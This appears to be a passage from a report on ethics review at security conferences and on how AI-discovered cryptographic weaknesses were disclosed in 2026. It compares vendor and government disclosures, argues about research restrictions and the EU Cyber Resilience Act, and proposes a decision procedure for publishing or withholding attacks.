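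Machine-learning conferences have similar rules, and IEEE S&P used ICLR's review process as a model. In 2025, ICLR required authors to follow its code of ethics but made a separate ethics statement optional. NeurIPS required a checklist that covered harmful uses, safeguards and board approval, and rejected papers that omitted it. ICML required a statement on the work's wider impact but accepted a standard sentence if the authors saw nothing specific to discuss.

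### Is conference review too uneven and too late?

Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, studied 99 calls for papers from four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. One interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of the conferences and accepted at another. Half of the interviewees complained that the rules change from year to year, as they did at USENIX Security for 2027. Ethics committees see only the papers that reviewers flag, so they can miss problems that a technically minded reviewer overlooks.

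Mandatory ethics statements can become a formality. Two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. Some interviewees doubted the effort was worthwhile, since few papers had raised serious concerns.

Supporters of the statements reply that the most troubling papers often come from authors who don't realize that ethics applies to their work. More than half of the interviewees said writing the section made them think about the ethics of their research. The interviews can't show how common these views are, and people who care about ethics were probably more willing to take part.

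Hantke and colleagues recommend three changes that could make review more consistent: shared rules for all four conferences, outside experts on the committees, and random checks of papers that nobody has flagged. USENIX Security already paired philosophers with technical reviewers in 2025.

The timing of ethics review is harder to fix, because rejecting a paper doesn't undo the harm. Supporters of rejection argue that it still discourages other researchers from doing the same thing. Some researchers have proposed registering studies in advance or creating shared boards that review them before they start. Three junior interviewees wanted to consult ethics committees early, but senior ones thought the committees lacked the time. A service that answered authors' ethics questions had already closed because few people used it.

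These proposals and the threat of rejection by a conference would do little to constrain a company's internal tests, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because a company can publish its results elsewhere. Someone outside the project team would have to review the plan for such a test before the first run and have the authority to stop the test.

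## When should a weakness be published, and when withheld?

Publishing a weakness helps people repair it, but may also help attackers exploit it. For software, the usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, which gives developers time to fix a flaw before it is published. This works less well for flaws in cryptographic algorithms. AI models found several such flaws in 2026, and the companies that ran the models disclosed them in very different ways.

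### How coordinated disclosure works for software

A researcher who finds a bug in an SSH program first reports it privately to the developers. They confirm the bug, write a fix and agree on a date with the researcher. On that date they release the fix, and the researcher can publish the details.

Many researchers also set a deadline, because a developer could otherwise ignore the report and leave users exposed for years. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives developers 90 days, then publishes the details if the bug is still not fixed. If the developers fix it in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the update.

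Disclosing a protocol flaw takes more coordination. The researchers who discovered Terrapin had to tell 33 makers of SSH software, but each maker could add the missing rule in an ordinary update.

A 90-day wait makes sense only if attackers are unlikely to find the bug in the meantime. That is less certain now that OpenSSH's developers have seen AI agents rediscover bugs within hours.

### Why flawed algorithms are harder to disclose

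An algorithm may have no single owner. NIST publishes the AES standard, but many organizations have built the cipher into libraries, chips and disks. A researcher who told all of them about a flaw would in effect be publishing it, while telling only a few would give them an advantage over everyone else.

Replacing an algorithm also takes years. Both ends of a connection have to support the new one, and Sabin (2026) points out in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that some equipment keeps the same protections for its whole working life. Cryptographers published a theoretical break of the hash function SHA-1 in 2005 and a practical one in 2017. NIST plans to finish retiring SHA-1 by the end of 2030.

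A new algorithm doesn't protect traffic that someone has already recorded, though signature schemes don't have this problem. If data has to stay secret for x years and the switch takes y years, the last session under the old algorithm takes place y years from now, so the attack has to stay unavailable to attackers for x + y years. For medical records that must remain private for 20 years and a switch that takes five, that is 25 years, or about 100 times Project Zero's deadline.

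Even a warning without details can help an attacker. Claude at first gave up on AES because it thought no better attack was possible, and an attacker who has read a warning that one exists would not have that reason to stop.

### Four disclosures in 2026

#### HAWK

In June, Anthropic told the designers of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, about its attack on the scheme. Before publishing, it also asked academics whether its findings were valid and shared advance copies with the US government and companies. It published the attack with demonstration code on 28 July and notified the public mailing list of NIST's competition at the same time.

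Publishing was an easy choice here because nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no users to protect, and NIST holds public competitions so that people can find such flaws before a scheme is adopted. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme.

Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with an immediate effect on real systems, and said the answer would need input from academia, government and industry.

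#### MiniMax

On 20 November, the Chinese AI company MiniMax released papers and code for a collection of cryptographic attacks, which it announced two days later. The attacks came mainly from an internal model, and the company's researchers checked them. According to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026), they include practical attacks on some signature schemes and on a reduced-round version of the block cipher ARADI.

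MiniMax also recovered 94 private keys in a public challenge based on McEliece, a post-quantum encryption method. Nobody had published solutions for 55 of them. Its programs ran up to 43,400 times faster than existing ones.

TechNode doesn't mention any advance notice to the designers. Notice would have made little difference for the McEliece keys, which the organizers had published as puzzles. For the signature schemes, it would have given the designers a chance to point out mistakes. But ordinary users had nothing to replace, because the targets were research designs, old competition entries and challenge problems, and the results don't establish an attack on AES, RSA or another mainstream standard.

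#### The lattice papers

Anthropic shared its results on lattices with several outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them. These cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members advise researchers on how to disclose an advance and reach the people it affects, as GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) explains. Matishak and Martin report that Anthropic also shared the results with the US government.

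The reviewers used the two weeks to work out what resources the main attack would need in practice, using AI models to help optimize it. They found no practical threat to the current standards, and their assessment came out on 30 November, the same day as the papers.

But news of the work had already begun to leak. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026) describes a closed meeting at MIT in November where researchers discussed it. Steve Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, then wrote a cryptic post on X that fed rumors that encryption had been broken.

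Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, of the main paper's title so he could later prove he had known it. Although the title can't be computed directly from the hash, anyone can hash a guessed title and check whether the two match. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Now It Can Be Told* that Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. A computer that tests a billion guesses a second can test a trillion titles in about 17 minutes. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random number to the title before hashing it.

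The title was accurate, but people couldn't learn from it whether their data was at risk, and it couldn't dispel the false rumor about RSA. On the morning of 30 November, the review group's website listed the group's members and purpose but did not yet have its first statement. A short notice a week earlier that the work didn't concern RSA and posed no practical threat would have countered the worst rumors without revealing the method.

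#### The weaknesses confirmed in December

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses they had found in deployed cryptography, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The public first learned of the discovery from the US agencies' warning on 2 December.

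The companies confirmed their role three days later. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

The warning led Google and Mozilla to speed up their move to stronger encryption, and OpenSSH to change its preferred signature methods. It also caused alarm, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptographic signatures, fell sharply. Experts tried to identify the affected algorithms from the NSA's list of methods to replace, but reached different conclusions.

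### Should governments restrict the research?

Two days after the warning, Shafi Goldwasser published the essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She welcomes caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research that produces them. She argues that mathematical discoveries won't stay within national borders or a handful of companies, so slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from finding the same things. Goldwasser received the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as she discloses in the essay.

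VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration had already asked leading AI companies to pause work that might help break encryption, partly for fear that China could steal it. Reuters cites two unnamed people who say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic as early as October (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026).

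Those people also say the NSA is considering three rules: AI companies' staff would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see significant findings first, and commercial users would be less able to search for weaknesses in algorithms. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA disputes the reports of a pause and says it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

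#### The case for restrictions

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results, because code-breaking is so important to national security. VandeHei calls the NSA's approach smart and proactive. The basic argument is that nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been developed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, supports letting the government decide but is less sure that a pause would achieve much. A pause might gain between a few months and two years. During that time, general progress in AI would keep making encryption easier to break, someone who stole a model could use it to search for attacks, and defenders wouldn't know what was about to fail.

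The time a pause gains depends on how far behind other countries are. A Reuters source cites estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. The investor Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects openly available Chinese models to make the same discoveries after six to nine months, while Mowshowitz guesses about a year. Most organizations need longer than any of these periods to replace an algorithm.

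The events of 2026 mostly support Goldwasser's argument about rediscovery. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography, though they haven't said whether they found the same ones. The day after Anthropic announced its attack on seven-round AES, other cryptographers submitted a paper that used a closely related idea. MiniMax's results show that a Chinese company already uses AI to search for attacks and publishes the ones it finds. But its targets were weaker than the ones that matter most, so the results don't show that it could have made the December discoveries.

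The disclosures also show how a pause could do harm. If Anthropic hadn't studied HAWK, NIST might have standardized a scheme much weaker than its designers believed. If neither company had looked for weaknesses in existing cryptography, the government would have had no findings to warn about in December. Altman himself points out that people who design new algorithms have to look for attacks, which may also work on older algorithms. A ban on finding attacks could therefore delay replacements for those older algorithms.

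None of this shows that publishing everything is safe. Nobody had deployed HAWK or MiniMax's targets as standards, and the lattice attack needed far too much computation to be practical. The only findings that may threaten systems in use are the ones the companies withheld. The leak of the lattice title also supports the government's worry about secrecy, because well-meaning experts couldn't keep even a harmless result quiet for two weeks.

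#### The case against secrecy

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, objects in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the government won't name the affected encryption and that the experts who could explain the problem are keeping quiet. Without solid information people panic, and upgrading computer systems in a panic is expensive. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers, let them speak, and make NIST its public voice instead of the NSA.

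The choice of agency matters because the NSA also breaks codes. If it saw every finding first, it could use an attack before anyone repaired the weakness. The US decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work through a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but Soghoian doesn't consider the process balanced. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used the December findings this way. It urged people to replace vulnerable methods, which would make an attack less useful to it.

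Castro (2026) adds in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that consumers, businesses and the government itself will be more exposed if researchers can't look for weaknesses. One of Reuters' sources says some foreign researchers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. In the 1990s, the US tried to control the use and export of strong encryption programs and eventually failed.

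The lattice case shows the value of independent experts. When the rumors spread, people outside Anthropic had already examined the results and could explain their practical importance. No comparable group has published an assessment of the December findings. Whitehouse's confirmation makes it less likely that the companies were mistaken, but it gives other cryptographers nothing to examine.

Keeping an attack secret has done less to stop people from preparing for it, because the replacement algorithms are already standards and an organization can adopt them without knowing how the attack works. But most organizations can't replace everything at once, so they need to know which algorithm is weak to decide what to replace first. The case for withholding the attack method is therefore much stronger than the case for withholding the algorithm's name. The name could guide an attacker's search,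 but the NSA's public list already narrows that search, and a well-funded attacker could investigate everything on the list.

### Who checks what a model has found?

People can take longer to check an attack than a model takes to find it, as with the seven-round AES attack. Anthropic expects the same problem in academic cryptography as in software security, where people can't keep up with the bugs that models find.

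If an unchecked result is wrong, publishing it can make people replace sound algorithms in a hurry, and reporting it privately can waste the time of the few experts who could be checking real problems. Researchers should therefore check the result as thoroughly as they can before they contact anyone.

If an attack runs quickly, researchers can demonstrate it by recovering randomly chosen keys. If the result is a theorem, as with the lattice attack, they can write a machine-checked proof, but experts still have to work out what the theorem means for real key sizes.

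A withheld attack is harder for outsiders to check, but there are ways to give evidence without revealing the method:

- Researchers can let a few independent experts examine it, and the experts can publish their judgment.
- They can solve a public challenge that nobody has solved before. Any of the 55 newly recovered McEliece keys would have been convincing even without MiniMax's code. This works only for practical attacks, and it tells adversaries that one exists.
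- They can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why.

Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* describes using zero-knowledge proofs to show that a result exists without revealing it, and reports that this backfired when Google kept a major quantum-computing result secret to prevent misuse. Even a successful proof would answer only one objection to secrecy. Others could be sure that the attack existed, but they couldn't study it to design something better.

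### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires some companies to report vulnerabilities, but it has no rule on whether researchers should publish them. Under the act as adopted in 2024, the reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of the other rules from 11 December 2027.

The duties fall on manufacturers that sell digital products in the EU. A manufacturer has to report when it learns that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. For an exploited vulnerability, there are three deadlines:

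1. Within 24 hours, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours, it provides general information about the flaw, the attack and any measures that users can take.
3. Within 14 days after a fix or another remedy becomes available, it sends a final report.

The reports go through a single platform to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer also has to inform affected users. The national team can delay passing a report to other countries if there are good security reasons.

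The law is meant for cases like SSHole, the OpenSSH password flaw that attackers quickly exploited. A company that sold a device containing the vulnerable software in the EU would have had to send a warning within a day of learning that someone was exploiting the flaw in its product. Organizations that support open-source projects without selling them have lighter duties.

A mathematical weakness could go unreported much longer. The duty to report depends on reliable evidence that someone has exploited the flaw, and an attacker who decrypts recorded traffic leaves no trace on the victim's computers. So discovering an attack like those confirmed in December doesn't by itself require a report. Researchers can still report any vulnerability to the European authorities voluntarily.

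The act raises the same concern as the NSA's proposed first look. In 2023, while lawmakers were negotiating it, dozens of security experts warned that intelligence agencies could misuse reports of unrepaired flaws, or that hackers could steal the reports. The European duty is narrower than the reported American proposal because it applies to a flaw only once attackers are using it.

### A procedure for deciding

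Once researchers have checked a result, four questions can help them decide what to publish and when. They should agree on the answers with someone outside the project, since a company may want publicity and an intelligence agency may want secrecy.

1. **Does anyone rely on the affected system?** If nobody does, the researchers tell the designers, give them a few weeks to respond, and publish everything. There is usually no need to wait before publishing an attack on a reduced-round cipher that uses known methods.
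2. **Could someone carry out the attack?** If it needs an impossible amount of data or a computer that doesn't exist, the researchers can publish the method after a short outside review. They should state clearly which systems are safe. If the attack is impractical now but likely to improve soon, they treat it as practical.
3. **Can the people affected repair the weakness quickly?** If an update is enough, the researchers follow coordinated disclosure with a deadline. If the repair will take years, they separate the warning from the method. They tell the public promptly which algorithm is weak and what should replace it, and keep the method back.
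4. **How soon will someone else find it?** The answer determines how long they can wait. If several teams with similar models are searching, even 90 days may be too long for a software bug.

A simple calculation shows why the last two questions belong together. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that an attacker finds the weakness independently. The chance that this happens during a repair lasting n months is

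1 − 0.95ⁿ

Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that someone else learns of a withheld weakness. The chance is about 14% over a three-month software repair and about 95% over the five years it might take to replace an algorithm. The weaknesses that take longest to repair need secrecy most, but secrecy is also least likely to last for them. The 5% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure, but even a 1% monthly chance adds up to about 45% over five years. Withholding the method can protect the most important systems while their owners replace the algorithm, but it can't protect everyone until the last old device is gone.

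The following table applies the procedure to several cases. The last two are hypothetical.

| Finding | In use? | Practical? | Quick repair? | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known type of attack on four-round AES | No | Yes | Not needed | Publish everything |
| HAWK attack | No | For the smallest version | Not needed | Tell the designers, then publish everything |
| Quantum attack on structured lattices | Yes | No | No | Get an outside review, then publish everything |
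| New login flaw in OpenSSH | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tell the developers and set a short deadline |
| Cheap attack on X25519 | Yes | Yes | No | Warn the public and withhold the method |

Researchers who withhold a method should set a date to reconsider the decision. They should do so sooner if another team publishes a similar idea, if there are signs of an attack, or if openly available models become able to find the weakness. Once any of these happens, secrecy mainly keeps the method from defenders and designers of new algorithms.

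For the December findings, the companies' decision to withhold the method fits this procedure if the attack is practical or likely to become so. But the public still doesn't know which algorithms are weak, and the companies haven't announced either a date for reconsidering the secrecy or an independent review whose results others can read.
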